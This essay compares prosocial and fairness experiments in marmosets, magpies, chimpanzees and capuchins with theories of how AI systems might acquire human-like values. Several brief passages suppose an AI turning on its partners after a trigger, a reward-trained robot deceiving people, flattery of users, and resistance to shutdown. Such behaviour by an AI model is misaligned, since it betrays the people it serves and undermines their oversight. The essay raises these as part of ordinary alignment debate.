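# Value similarity and cognitive architecture in animals and machines

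## What is being compared: values, distance and architecture

Comparative psychology compares the minds and behaviour of different species. Since the early 2000s, researchers in the field have tested many animals to see whether they will give food to a neighbour, help one in difficulty, or object when a neighbour gets the better share. Most of this work set out to explain where human cooperation came from, but it also bears on artificial intelligence. Some people expect trained AI systems to end up with values very unlike ours because their minds are built so differently. Animals offer a partial check on that reasoning, since some species are close to humans in descent and brain design and others are very distant.

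The distance hypothesis is that values grow less similar as evolutionary or architectural distance grows. If it holds for machines as well as animals, developers cannot count on a capable AI to share human concern for others, because its design is further from ours than any animal's. If it doesn't hold among animals, that weakens one reason to expect alien values in machines, though other reasons may remain.

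The simplest version of the hypothesis has a problem, because kinship to humans alone would not predict that magpies outdo chimpanzees on a test of giving. Chimpanzees, together with bonobos, are our closest living relatives. Yet *The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation* (Burkart, Allon and colleagues, 2014) reports that in a feeding test given to 15 primate species, small South American monkeys called marmosets fed their group mates far more readily than chimpanzees did. When Horn, Scheer and colleagues (2016) adapted the test for birds in *Proactive prosociality in a cooperatively breeding corvid, the azure-winged magpie (Cyanopica cyana)*, their magpies delivered food in nearly every late trial. Chimpanzees are not indifferent to each other, however. *The perception of prosocial agents by chimpanzees and humans* (Brocard, Berton and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that wild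 chimpanzees adopt orphans and warn companions of deadly threats. Captive ones help in some experiments and ignore a partner's needs in others.

### What counts as a value

A value is a lasting preference that guides choices across situations. For example, someone who gives food, time and money to friends and strangers for years values other people's welfare. Handing over half a sandwich once may not reflect that value, because the giver may just be full.

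Animal experiments mostly test for signs of two values. One is concern for others, and its sign is prosocial behaviour, a voluntary act that benefits another with little or no gain to the actor. The other is inequity aversion, which means objecting to a division because one party gets more than another. It is called "disadvantageous" when the objector has less.

Researchers disagree about how much the word "prosocial" should imply. *The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour* (Kopp, Kanngiesser and colleagues, 2024) sets three conditions: the act benefits someone else, the actor intends that outcome, and nobody forces the actor. It deliberately leaves motive open, so the actor may care about the recipient, enjoy feeling competent, or expect repayment later. *Critical issues in experimental studies of prosociality in non-human species* (Marshall-Pescini, Dale and colleagues, 2016) reports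 that most researchers likewise define prosocial acts by costs and benefits, but some require concern for others. The narrower definition is the relevant one for comparing values, because a monkey that feeds its neighbour in expectation of repayment does not share the value of a person who does it out of kindness. However, experiments are much better at establishing that an act is prosocial in the broader sense.

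It also matters whose values the animals are supposed to resemble. Burkart and colleagues' human data came from 21 children between four and seven years old, in three kindergarten groups in Zurich, whom the experimenters tested with no teacher in the room. That was a sensible way to give people the same task as monkeys, but it is a limited sample of human values, and "similar to humans" on that task means similar to those children.

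### From a pulled handle to a motive

Marmosets can't explain their choices, so researchers have to infer their values from what they choose. A feeding test used by Burkart and colleagues shows how much work that inference takes. In this version of the group service test, any member of a group can work a device that gives food to others but never to the animal working it. A board slides on inclined rails outside the cage, with a handle at one end and a bowl at the other, more than two arms' lengths from the handle. An animal that pulls the handle brings the bowl within its neighbours' reach but not its own, and the board rolls back as soon as the animal lets go.

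Suppose a monkey pulls a board by its handle and a neighbour gets to eat. The monkey may care whether the neighbour eats. It may also be repeating, out of habit, a movement that got it food during training, when the food was close to the handle. It may be curious about the board or enjoy moving it. Or it may feed its neighbours because they tend to feed it.

To rule out play and curiosity, the experimenters ran sessions with an empty bowl, which they touched audibly with a stick so that it still drew attention. To reduce the influence of habit, they scored only the last two of five test sessions, each with 70 regular trials, since by then every animal had had ample chance to learn that pulling earned it nothing. In groups that kept giving, they then blocked access to the bowl, usually with fine mesh, so that a pull brought the food close but fed nobody. An animal that pulls because it cannot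 resist the sight of food should carry on, while one that pulls to feed others should gradually stop. None of these controls rules out hope of a return, because a monkey that fed its neighbours in the expectation of repayment would pass them all.

In *Marmoset prosociality is intentional*, Burkart and van Schaik (2020) divided a cage so that pulling a handle delivered food to a separate compartment. A group of eight marmosets pulled in 16% of 25 trials when that compartment was empty and in 56% when half the group was inside it. Twice as many animals were near the handle in the empty condition, so if excitement at company had caused the pulling, they should have pulled more in that condition. In another group, 79% of 231 successful pulls ended in the same second that the recipient took the food. This is good evidence that the marmosets were trying to get food to somebody, but weaker evidence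 about why they wanted to. The 16% and 56% come from a single group that always did the empty condition first. Burkart and van Schaik also found that individuals that gave more in the group test tended to give more in a separate test with one partner at a time. This finding is more relevant to the word "value", because one would expect it if a lasting preference lay behind both.

Goats are a harder case. Pahl, Rault and colleagues (2025), in *Do goats exhibit prosocial motivation?*, built a pivoting arm with a platform at one end and a food dispenser at the other, so that a goat standing on the platform lowered food for its partner. They called a push "selfish" if the goat headed for the dispenser within five seconds of stepping off, and "prosocial" if it did not. About two thirds of 1,581 pushes were selfish by that measure. The goats pushed more often when the dispenser held food, but not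 necessarily because they cared about feeding the partner. The pushing goats reached the food themselves in 12.9% of cases, and the sessions without food also lacked the light and motor noise that normally accompanied a delivery. Pushes were also more likely to be labelled "prosocial" when there was no food to give (an estimated 53% with an empty dispenser, compared with 26% in the second session with food). Pahl and colleagues accept that they cannot separate prosocial motives from selfish ones, or from exploration and play.

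The number of animals counted as prosocial also depends on the criterion researchers use. Bhattacharjee, Cousin and colleagues (2023), in *Prosociality in a despotic society*, credited 9 of 25 Japanese macaques with "genuine prosocial intent" because they pressed a handle more often in the test than in the controls, continued to do so across sessions, and did not need begging from the recipients to prompt them. The more recent *Despotism promotes dyadic cooperation through enhanced interdependencies in non-human primate societies* (2026) only requires an animal to push more often in the test than in at least one of the two controls, on the ground that other animals' pushing limits each individual's opportunities.

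A failure to give is also hard to interpret. Brocard and colleagues showed four chimpanzees and 16 university students short clips in which one individual groomed, hit or otherwise acted on another, and let them touch either figure on a screen. They found no evidence that the two species differed in their choices, and they suggest that chimpanzees and humans perceive kind and unkind acts similarly but respond to them differently. Four chimpanzees are too few to establish much, and touching a figure may reflect attention more than liking. But the suggestion matters for every giving test, because a chimpanzee that leaves the handle alone may have no concern for its neighbour, or may have some and not act on it.

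### Evolutionary distance

Evolutionary distance is the time since two species last shared an ancestor. Geneticists can estimate it in years by comparing DNA. Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025), in *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, date the split between the human and chimpanzee lines to between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago. For macaques, *Brain activity, disruption and connectivity comparisons identify origins of human metacognition* (2026) gives about 25 million years and *Sex Differences in Brain Transcriptomes of Juvenile Cynomolgus Macaques* (2025) gives 26.8 million.

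Craig, Hedges and Kumar (2024), in *Completing a molecular timetree of primates*, assembled a dated family tree of 455 primate species. It dates the first split among monkeys and apes, which separated the American monkeys (including marmosets) from the line that led to humans, to 42.2 million years ago. Conventional estimates put the split between the dogs' branch of mammals and ours at roughly 90 million years ago. For birds, Barba-Montoya, Craig and Kumar (2025), in *Integrating phylogenies with chronology to assemble the tree of life*, use 319 million years, the median of published estimates for the chicken, and the same date applies to every other bird. Octopuses split from our line more than 500 million years ago, according to *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (2026).

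| Animal | Millions of years since its line split from ours | Others at the same distance |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 5.5–6.3 | Bonobo |
| Macaque | about 25–27 | Baboons |
| Marmoset | about 42 | Capuchins, squirrel monkeys |
| Dog | roughly 90 | Wolves, goats |
| Magpie | about 319 | Ravens, parrots, chickens |
| Octopus | more than 500 | Squid, insects |

The last column matters for the distance hypothesis. Magpies and ravens are equally distant from humans, so that distance can't explain any difference in giving between them. The same is true of marmosets and capuchins.

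The date when two lineages split also doesn't measure how much they have changed since, because lineages evolve at different speeds. Even the genetic relationship between two species is an average over many histories. Yoo and colleagues infer that about 40% of the ape genome outside the sex chromosomes shows incomplete lineage sorting, which means that the family tree of a stretch of DNA can differ from that of the species, so that on some stretches a human is closer to a gorilla than to a chimpanzee.

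### Architectural distance

Cognitive architecture is how a mind represents information, learns and decides, as distinct from what rewards it and what it has experienced. Architectural distance is how much two minds differ in those respects. It has no agreed unit, and different possible proxies for it rank the animals differently.

Counting neurons is the simplest way to compare architectures. Horn and colleagues note that corvids, the crow family, have neuron counts similar to those of many primates, despite more than 300 million years of separate evolution. An adult octopus has about 500 million neurons, in the range of a ferret, according to *Embryonic development of a centralised brain in coleoid cephalopods* (2024). But a count doesn't capture how neurons are arranged. Unlike any mammal, an octopus has a central brain between its eyes and a neural cord running down each arm. *Giant genome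 of the vampire squid* (2025) describes the nervous systems of octopuses and squid as similar to mammals' in size but distinct in structure.

One could compare wiring instead. The 2026 study that dates the macaque split also compared wiring in the prefrontal cortex, the region at the front of the brain. One human area there matched no single macaque area that the researchers examined, but closely resembled two of them combined. This is an architectural difference between fairly close relatives, and no one can say whether it is larger or smaller than the difference between, say, a marmoset's memory and a dog's. Similarity in wiring does not have to follow descent either. *Evolutionary Convergence of the Arcuate Fasciculus in Marmosets and Humans* (2025) reports that a major fibre pathway of the cortex is similar in the two species and attributes this to convergent evolution, in which lineages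 separately evolve a similar trait that their common ancestor lacked.

### Four differences inside "a different kind of mind"

When people say that an AI or an octopus has a different kind of mind, they usually mean more than a different architecture. The phrase covers at least four things, each of which can vary while the others stay much the same.

Cognitive architecture is distinct from innate reward signals, the built-in responses that make some outcomes rewarding or unpleasant before any learning. Cats and dogs learn in broadly similar ways, but sugar rewards only dogs because cats lack the working sweetness receptor that dogs have.

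Species can also be compared by way of life. Human mothers get a lot of help raising their children, as do marmoset mothers, but chimpanzee mothers do not. Marmosets are therefore more like us in this respect, although chimpanzees are more closely related to us. Octopuses solve problems and use tools, abilities that people tend to associate with a rich social life in mammals and birds, but they live mostly alone and die young.

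The last of these is experience. Two chimpanzees with the same brain design and inborn rewards may still treat their neighbours differently if one grew up in a forest and the other in a zoo. Brocard and colleagues mention one proposed reason, that captive animals depend less on each other for survival. They also mention an objection, that people help strangers they do not depend on.

Species usually differ in nervous system, inborn rewards, way of life and individual experience all at once. If an octopus ignored a hungry neighbour, the cause could be its distributed nervous system, the absence of any inborn pleasure in company, its solitary habits, or a life spent in a tank. Knowing that octopuses and humans have evolved separately for 500 million years would not help anyone choose among these explanations.

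A language model does not combine these factors the way animals do. Its developers start with a network of random adjustable numbers and train it to predict the next fragment of text in a large body of mostly human writing, adjusting the numbers to reduce its errors. They then train it further on examples of good answers and on scores from people, other models or automatic checks, so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The model shares no ancestor with any animal, so its evolutionary distance from humans is undefined rather than very large, and only the architectural half of the distance hypothesis can apply to it. Its architecture has little in common with a brain's. It has no young to raise and no group to live in, and its developers choose its reward signals. But its training data came mostly from people, so in that one respect it is closer to humans than a chimpanzee is.

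## Theories of where values come from, and what each predicts

How much a language model's values can be shaped by human training data depends on where values come from. A machine might learn concern for others from what people have written if that concern comes mainly from experience, but if it depends on fine details of the human brain, a machine could read everything people have written and still not share it. There are at least six accounts of where values come from, five by people writing about AI and one from the study of animal behaviour. Some explain why evolution favoured kindness and others explain how an individual becomes kind, so they are not all rivals, but they lead to different predictions about chimpanzees, magpies and machines.

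### Kindness as a quirk of human design

In *Niceness is unnatural* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, defends the architectural half of the distance hypothesis in detail. He is responding to the argument that many types of mind might become kind if they grew up among others and were rewarded for treating them well. According to this argument, caring about others is useful in a social world because people can often spot cheats and prefer partners who really care. It is also based on the observations that no simple change to human psychology seems to give people many more descendants, and that sociopaths have not taken over the population.

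He doubts this for four reasons. One is that other traits could have helped our ancestors in the same way kindness did. Kind people left more children, presumably because others trusted them and formed alliances with them, but people also trust those who have a reputation for honesty or whose minds are easy to read. An AI that is rewarded for cooperating might acquire one of those traits instead of kindness.

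Human kindness also varies along many dimensions. Other possible minds could differ from ours in how far they adopt someone else's aims, how long they stay patient, and which kinds of cheating they notice. Soares attributes the human form of kindness to the ancestral environment and to a brain with slow neurons and limited energy. A mind with a different form of kindness might behave well for years and then turn on its partners in response to a trigger nobody had guarded against, much as power corrupts humans.

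Soares's point about empathy depends most directly on architecture. Because humans have similar minds, a person can predict someone else using the same machinery that models their own mind. If human brains do this, a thought about someone else's pain is already in the same format as a thought about one's own, and imagining it can easily hurt. An AI might model itself in one way and people in another, and might have nothing that corresponds closely to pain. It could then predict suffering accurately without being troubled by it, even after training that would have made a human child more compassionate. Soares offers this as an example of how a different architecture can respond differently to similar training, but he does not claim to know that empathy works this way.

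An AI may lose its kindness when it tries to make its goals consistent. Suppose training leaves an AI kind only toward people it can see, just as people will rush to save a drowning child in front of them but not a distant one. If the AI noticed the inconsistency, it could extend its kindness to everyone or drop it altogether. Soares expects the result to depend heavily on small differences in how the AI resolves such conflicts.

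One commenter objected to the word "unnatural" in the title because niceness arises "often and reliably in nature", and suggested "contingent" instead. The objection is partly about wording, but it points to relevant evidence. If concern for others evolved separately in several lineages, it probably doesn't depend on as many human details as Soares supposes. The origins have to be separate, though, because related species may have inherited the trait from a common ancestor. And a magpie that feeds its neighbour may have quite different triggers and limits from a generous person, as Soares would expect. Another commenter thought the whole dispute depended on how much the details of kindness can vary before the result stops being kind. Soares shows that the details could vary, but doesn't establish that limit.

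Empathy may also involve more than one system. Heyes (2018) distinguishes an automatic system, which develops early in humans and exists in many other animals, from a controlled one, which develops later and may be unique to humans insofar as it involves working out what others think. The automatic system alone produces emotional contagion, as when one animal's alarm spreads to another, so an animal doesn't need a human brain to react to another's distress. But Soares's shortcut concerns imagined pain, which seems closer to the controlled kind of empathy, so contagion in other species would not refute him.

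His account would be less plausible if species with very differently organised brains had repeatedly evolved a concern for others that resembles ours in detail, including whom they help and when they stop. He could still attribute the resemblance to slow neurons and limited energy, which magpies and octopuses share with us. An artificial agent would be a better test because computers don't have those constraints. If it modelled itself and others in separate formats, and still came to care about others after human-like training, the argument from empathy would fail.

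### Values as the residue of rewarding experiences

Shard theory puts more weight on what happens to a mind during its life. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), describes Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's proposal that human values are "contextually activated influences on decision-making", or shards. They think shards form through reinforcement, the process by which a reward strengthens whatever led to it. For example, when someone tells a joke and sees a friend smile, the smile activates the brain's reward system, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that came before it, such as the decision to spend time with the friend. After enough of these events, friendly plans come to mind more readily in similar situations. By then the person cares about the friend, and not just about the reward signal.

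David Udell's *Shard Theory* (2022) presents the theory as a research programme on how the rewards an agent receives relate to the values it learns, with predictions for humans and for artificial agents that learn from rewards. Some shard theorists add that values form almost independently of architecture. On their view, a large transformer (the design behind most language models) and a large convolutional network (common in image recognition) should end up with similar values if they receive the same data in the same order.

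Without qualification, that claim would contradict the architectural half of the distance hypothesis. But a defender of the theory narrowed it considerably in an online discussion. When a sceptic asked whether a human who grew up with a dog's brain would have different values, the defender agreed that they would. Dogs probably have different innate reward signals for taste and smell, so the child would come to love different foods.

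Suppose the child has a human body and human reward signals, and only the rest of its brain is a dog's. The defender still expected different values, because a smaller cortex would limit what the child could do and therefore what could happen to it. A child who never learns to read will never have a rewarding experience with a book, and so will not come to value reading. But the defender thought that once we know the child's reward signals and abilities, knowing its architecture tells us little more about its values. Deafness affects someone's values in the same way whether the cause is in the ear or the brain. Similarly, the child with the dog's brain would have values much like those of a disabled human with similar abilities.

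So value formation is independent of architecture only if reward signals and capabilities stay the same. No two species meet that condition, so researchers can hardly test the claim by comparing animals. AI developers can test it more easily by giving two designs the same data and rewards, then comparing their values once the designs are about equally capable.

The condition also narrows the disagreement with Soares. Two minds might predict other people's pain equally well, one by using its own pain machinery and the other by a separate calculation. If only abilities matter, the two should develop similar values after the same training. Soares would expect compassion only in the mind that uses its own pain machinery. A shard theorist could reply that imagining pain hurts that mind, so the two minds received different reward signals. But this reply counts much of what Soares calls architecture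 as part of the reward signal.

Critics have also pointed out that many human values are substantially heritable, which seems surprising if people learn them. It would be less surprising if people inherited differences in what they find rewarding, as shard theory allows. The theory's defenders would then need to say which rewards are inborn and how specific they are.

According to a reader's summary of Pope's *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), Pope expects real AI systems to occupy a small region of the space of possible minds, as humans do, and to resemble humans partly because they learn from human writing. Shard theory would be less plausible if two equally capable networks with the same data and rewards ended up with sharply different values.

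### Innate social drives

In the shard theorists' example, the friend's smile is already rewarding. Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, has spent years studying why it would be. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) he divides the brain into a learning part, which includes the cortex and starts out random, and a steering part, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem and which genes specify. He places human social instincts in the steering part and thinks they give rise to compassion, friendship and the sense of justice, as well as spite. His *Social drives 1* (2025) treats all the innate drives as a reward function, a rule that scores what happens to the animal. Pain is scored as bad, eating when hungry is scored as good, and the function has dozens of other entries.

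Two of those entries, Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward, matter most for kindness. As Byrnes explains in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend feels good and unpleasant to think that a friend feels bad. Approval Reward is the same response when the friend is thinking about you. It makes people want their friends to like them and leads them to take pride in following norms when nobody is watching. Both drives reverse toward enemies, making people enjoy an enemy's suffering and pick fights. A mind with the full set of human drives would therefore share our cruelty as well as our kindness.

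Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* lends some support to this way of dividing the problem. It separates architectures and learning rules, which AI researchers have largely mastered, from training signals, which they have explored much less. It suggests that evolution may have built many highly specific training signals into the brain, each suited to what an animal's way of life requires it to learn. This hypothesis about brains does not establish that Byrnes has found the right signals for kindness.

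Byrnes does not think a mind without social drives could learn kindness by watching kind people. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) he imagines someone who sees a man called Ahmed queue for ice cream. The observer learns that queueing leads to ice cream, and perhaps what Ahmed wants, but won't want to queue unless they already like ice cream. Byrnes therefore disagrees with anyone who hopes that empathy will come automatically with a good model of other people. Hunters, for example, predict what an animal will do in order to kill it.

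Language models are an exception because of how they learn. When a person observes someone else's action, the brain updates its predictions, but the person copies the action only if something makes copying attractive. Initial training makes a language model more likely to produce the words in its training text in similar contexts, without requiring a motive to imitate. Since people with social drives wrote that text, the model reproduces, at least to some extent, behaviour that those drives caused.

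Byrnes uses made-up odds of producing a difficult mathematical proof to illustrate how much he credits to imitation. A random network might produce the proof with probability 10⁻⁵⁰. Learning to predict text might raise that to 0.1%, training on human or AI feedback to 1%, and training on automatically checked answers to 30%. On those figures, learning to predict text accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten by which the odds improve. The odds of a correct proof are weak evidence about kindness, but the example shows why he thinks later training mostly selects among behaviours that the model has already learned from people.

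In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Byrnes (2025) contrasts this with AI agents that get their goals from rewards alone. Such an agent will have no Approval Reward unless its programmers write one into the reward function, and nobody yet knows how to do that. He expects that if someone secretly rewarded a robot for following rules, the robot would learn to want people to notice it following rules, and would deceive them when that worked better. He expects future AI to get its goals this way, but his account of today's language models doesn't depend on that forecast.

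His theory also predicts that a language model's kindness will weaken as training on task success grows relative to imitation, because training on task success favours whatever works, including cheating. In the discussion under *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, one side argues that an AI that kept learning for centuries without people would need some objective to decide which new ideas to keep, and that this objective would eventually outweigh whatever the AI had absorbed from human text. Another participant thinks deliberate character training would more likely than not keep such systems nice. Neither view rests on an experiment, but measuring whether kindness rises or falls with more task training would provide evidence about both.

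For animals, the theory predicts that evolutionary distance matters only where lineages have gained or lost the relevant drives. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022), Byrnes argues that rodent studies have clearly established that groups of neurons, especially in the hypothalamus, can orchestrate innate social reactions. Innate social circuitry is therefore not unique to humans, although a rodent's need not resemble ours. The clearest evidence against Byrnes's view would be an artificial agent, trained without social rewards or human data, that still came to help others to its own detriment, even when it could gain nothing in return.

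The right drives would not guarantee the right values either. Byrnes warns in *Notes on technical alignment* that our values developed in human bodies, at human speed and among other people. A powerful AI with only Sympathy Reward might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips because that would make them feel good.

### A mammalian core

Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, also trace values to old parts of the brain, but they start from what mammals have in common. They propose an informal breakdown of human values into mammalian values, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural evolution. For the mammalian values, they draw on Jaak Panksepp and Lucy Biven, who describe seven emotional systems that all mammals share: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic/grief, and play. Care leads animals to nurture their young and other loved ones. Panic/grief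 makes separation painful, which pushes animals back toward each other.

These systems lie mostly below the cortex. Panksepp holds that living species differ more in their higher cortical abilities than in these older regions, which would explain how a dog and its owner can differ so much in intelligence and still become attached to each other. Sarma and Hay suggest that apparent conflicts between human cultures may also hide shared values. They compare such conflicts to a disagreement between two friends about whether to eat Indian or Italian food. If one really wants spice and the other wants noodles, Thai food will suit both.

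Their practical aim is to help an AI learn human values by watching people. Such an AI has to start with a rough guess about what people want, and they think the mammalian systems would be a good one. They do not assume that an AI would have these values unprompted, because they accept the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. In their thought experiment, an AI with a mammalian core studies the world's books and films and gradually learns the finer details of human values. A language model gets the books without the core, so on this account it should learn what people say they value, but not necessarily have the drives behind those values.

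The theory predicts broad similarity among mammals, which may not extend to other animals. But a shared care system can't by itself explain why marmosets feed their group mates so much more readily than chimpanzees do, since both are mammals. Perhaps the system is stronger in marmosets, or extends to more individuals, but that difference would still need explaining. If magpies' giving comes from much the same emotional circuits, "mammalian" is too narrow a word, and if it comes from other circuits, the mammalian core is not the only route to prosocial behaviour. Sarma and Hay do not say what they would expect of birds.

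Fairness would be another test of the theory. None of the seven systems is a sense of fairness, so the theory most naturally implies that inequity aversion comes from human cognition and culture. Clear evidence of inequity aversion across many mammals would suggest that the list is incomplete, or that simpler emotions such as rage can produce it.

### Values from staying alive

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) traces all value back to the first cells. A living thing must keep rebuilding itself from food and energy or die, so things that help it continue are good for it and things that threaten it are bad. Even a bacterium changes direction when the food around it thins out.

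Natural selection would be a poor way for an individual to learn what is bad for it, because the individual would die in the process. Organisms have therefore evolved internal stand-ins for selection, which the psychologist Donald Campbell called vicarious selectors. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry before the poison can kill it. More elaborate selectors came later, such as those that let an animal avoid a thorn bush by sight rather than by touch. Feelings and social norms are further layers of the same system.

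Heylighen credits a language model with acquired preferences but no inherent values, because it does not have to keep itself alive. If the power fails, the model stops and does nothing to restore the supply. Its preferences come from human text, which carries human values along with information. A model asked to complete a sentence about killing innocent people will very probably write that killing them is wrong, because people usually continue such sentences that way.

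Heylighen uses this to reject the orthogonality thesis. A 500-word answer drawn from a 10,000-word vocabulary has 10,000⁵⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰⁰, possible forms, and no computer could score them all against a separate list of goals. A model can answer because its training has made most continuations improbable, and the same training makes cruel ones improbable too. In his view, the model learns what is relevant and what is acceptable at the same time.

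He also argues, against the usual worry about distance, that a language model's lack of an evolutionary past would make it less likely than an animal to want power, although it might flatter its users too much. Evolution made organisms compete for resources and dominance, while developers and users select AI systems for usefulness.

The argument about text is stronger than the argument about safety. Models learn what people approve of, but human writing also contains villains, wars and plots, which a model can learn to continue. The calculation with 10²⁰⁰⁰ answers shows that no mind can consider every option, but a mind with bad goals might still find shortcuts that serve them. An AI without a body can also have a reason to stay switched on, because most tasks are harder to finish after a shutdown.

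Acquired preferences count as values if they last long enough, so a model's concern for people is a value, whatever its origin, if it holds up across very different situations. The hardest test of Heylighen's theory would be a model that persistently resisted shutdown without instructions that called for it. But he could attribute the resistance to imitation, since the people who wrote the training text mostly wanted to live. Testing an agent that had never learned from people would rule out that explanation.

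### Values as answers to the problems of living together

Behavioural ecologists study how natural selection fits behaviour to an animal's circumstances. They would expect concern for others wherever helping has tended to spread the helper's genes, whether or not the species are closely related. The standard example is help for relatives. The biologist William Hamilton showed that selection can favour helping when *rb* > *c*, where *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, *b* is the number of extra offspring the recipient gains, and *r* is their relatedness, roughly the chance that they share a given gene through recent common descent. Full siblings have an *r* of one half, so selection can favour a bird giving up one chick to help a full sibling raise three more, because half of three is more than one.

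Helping a stranger can also benefit the helper, if the stranger returns the favour or if each needs the other to survive. Ecologists therefore look for features of social life that make such benefits common. One is cooperative breeding, in which animals other than the parents regularly help raise the young. Another is social tolerance, which is how evenly group members can reach the same food without being driven off. Burkart and colleagues used cooperative breeding to explain why marmosets give so readily. If they are right, a distantly related species that raises its young cooperatively may resemble us more than a close relative that doesn't.

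Behavioural ecology explains why a behaviour evolved, but animals with different motives could behave the same way. A marmoset might feed an infant because it enjoys seeing the infant eat, or because it can't bear the begging. Selection would favour either motive if the infant survived. Behavioural ecology is therefore compatible with the innate drives Byrnes describes, which could have evolved because they lead animals to help, and with Soares's point that kindness is only one way to secure cooperation.

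Ecologists also have to say in advance which problem is relevant. Otherwise their theory predicts nothing, because almost every species has some feature that could explain its generosity after the fact. A fair test would compare many species on the same task. The ecological account would be weakened if close relatives still resembled each other most after researchers controlled for how they live.

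The ecological theory predicts little about language models, for which the nearest equivalent to an ecology is the set of pressures that developers and users apply. If those pressures reward pleasing the user, we would expect models to behave in ways that please the user, which may or may not include concern for anyone's welfare.

### How the predictions differ

Most of these papers are about AI and don't mention magpies, so the animal predictions below are inferred from the mechanisms they propose. A cooperative species distantly related to humans helps distinguish the theories better than a chimpanzee does, because its ancestry would suggest values unlike ours while its way of life would suggest similar ones.

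| Theory | Close relative, such as a chimpanzee | Distant cooperative species, such as a magpie | AI trained on human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | Closer to human kindness than most species | Cooperates, but with different motives, triggers or limits | May act kindly, but probably not in a human way, and may drop it on reflection |
| Shard theory | Similar where rewards, abilities and experiences are similar | Similar under the same conditions, whatever its descent | Fairly human, if its rewards reinforce what it learned from people |
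| Byrnes | Similar if it has the same social drives | Similar if it evolved comparable drives | Mostly kind while imitation dominates, less so as training on task success grows |
| Sarma and Hay | Same emotional core, with different cognition and culture | No clear prediction outside mammals | Knows human culture but lacks the core unless someone adds it |
| Heylighen | Inherent values that serve its own survival | Inherent values that serve its own survival | Human values by default, with no drive of its own to survive or dominate |
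| Behavioural ecology | Differs from humans where its way of life differs | Resembles humans in helping if it faces similar social problems | Depends on what developers and users reward |

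## Fairness experiments: do animals object to unequal pay?

The theories differ more over fairness than over most values. Sarma and Hay's account suggests that only humans have a sense of fairness, whereas a behavioural ecologist would expect one in any species whose members depend on partners who might take more than their share. If the distance hypothesis is right, chimpanzees should object to unfair treatment much as people do, monkeys less, and birds least. Researchers have looked for such objections for more than twenty years, mostly by giving two animals different rewards for the same task.

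### The capuchin experiment

In 2003 Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal published the experiment that started this field. They put two capuchin monkeys from the same social group in neighbouring compartments separated by mesh, so each could see what the other got. Brosnan gave one monkey a small granite rock as a token and held out her open hand. If the monkey returned the rock within 60 seconds, she gave it a piece of food from a bowl that both monkeys could see. The monkeys alternated until each had had 25 turns.

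Five females completed four versions of the test. In one, both monkeys earned cucumber. In another, the subject still earned cucumber while the partner earned a grape, which capuchins much prefer. In the effort control, the partner got the grape without returning a token. In the food control, there was no partner, and Brosnan put a grape in the empty compartment on every turn, so the grapes piled up.

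In a 2003 study at Emory University, monkeys completed 95% of token exchanges when they and a partner both earned cucumber. They completed 60% when the partner earned a grape and 20% when the partner got one for free. When they didn't complete an exchange, they kept the token, refused the cucumber, or threw it out of the chamber. But they also completed only 55% when the grapes went to an empty compartment.

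The 55% rate without a partner is just as important as the fall from 95% to 60% that made the experiment famous. The monkeys then had nobody to be worse off than, yet they refused about as often as when a partner was eating grapes. The psychologist Clive Wynne made this objection in 2004, as Fletcher (2008) recounts. Brosnan and de Waal had noted that refusals became more common during a session when a partner was getting the grapes and less common when nobody was, but with five monkeys, neither trend was statistically significant. The monkeys also saw no grapes in the equal-pay version, so unequal pay was not the only thing that changed.

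In *A comparative perspective on the human sense of justice*, Brosnan (2023) writes that the controls had no strong effect, which is hard to reconcile with the 55%. She also reports that primates in later experiments were no more likely to refuse when their partner had less work to do. The most dramatic figure from 2003, the 20%, therefore looks unreliable.

### Unfairness or disappointment

The disappointment hypothesis is that an animal refuses food because it expected better, regardless of what its partner receives. In one version, the animal is disappointed in the food, because cucumber is less appealing after it has seen a grape. In the other, it is disappointed in the person, who could have given it a grape but didn't.

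Researchers can tell these explanations apart only by including conditions in which the predicted results differ. In the table below, "more" means more refusals than when no better food is visible.

| What happens to the grape | Inequity aversion | Disappointment in the food | Disappointment in the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person gives it to the partner | More | More | More |
| A person shows it to both animals, then gives both cucumber | No change | More | More |
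| A person puts it in an empty cage | No change | More | More |
| A machine delivers it to the partner | More | More | No change |
| A machine delivers it to an empty cage | No change | More | No change |

In 2017, Jan Engelmann and colleagues tested nine chimpanzees, with either a person or a machine handing out the food. The chimpanzee always got the worse food, while the better food went either to a partner or to an empty room. *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions* (Radovanović, Lorskens and colleagues, 2025) reports that the chimpanzees refused more often when a person handed out the food than when a machine did, whether or not a partner was there. This would be expected if they were disappointed in the person. A later experiment on long-tailed macaques gave results in line with the chimpanzees', according to the Leibniz Association's *The evolution of the sense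 of fairness*.

The disappointed chimpanzee may still have a social expectation that people who can treat it well should do so. But this expectation doesn't require it to compare its own pay with anyone else's, which inequity aversion does by definition.

### Results from apes to rats

*No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals* (Ritov, Völter and colleagues, 2024) lists the published conclusions of experiments in which an animal could accept or refuse a reward. The numbers below show how many animals were in each study.

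| Animals | Studies reporting inequity aversion | Studies reporting none |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees | 20 in 2005; 16 in 2010, males only; 18 in 2014, females only | 6 in 2009; 24 in 2015; 9 in 2017 |
| Other great apes | None on the list | 5 bonobos; 4 and 5 orangutans; 8 gorillas |
| Macaques | 20 rhesus macaques; 15 long-tailed macaques, only with moderate effort | 12 long-tailed macaques |
| Capuchins | 5 in 2003; 13 in 2007; 15 in 2018, only for low-value food | 7 in 2009; 6 in 2015 |
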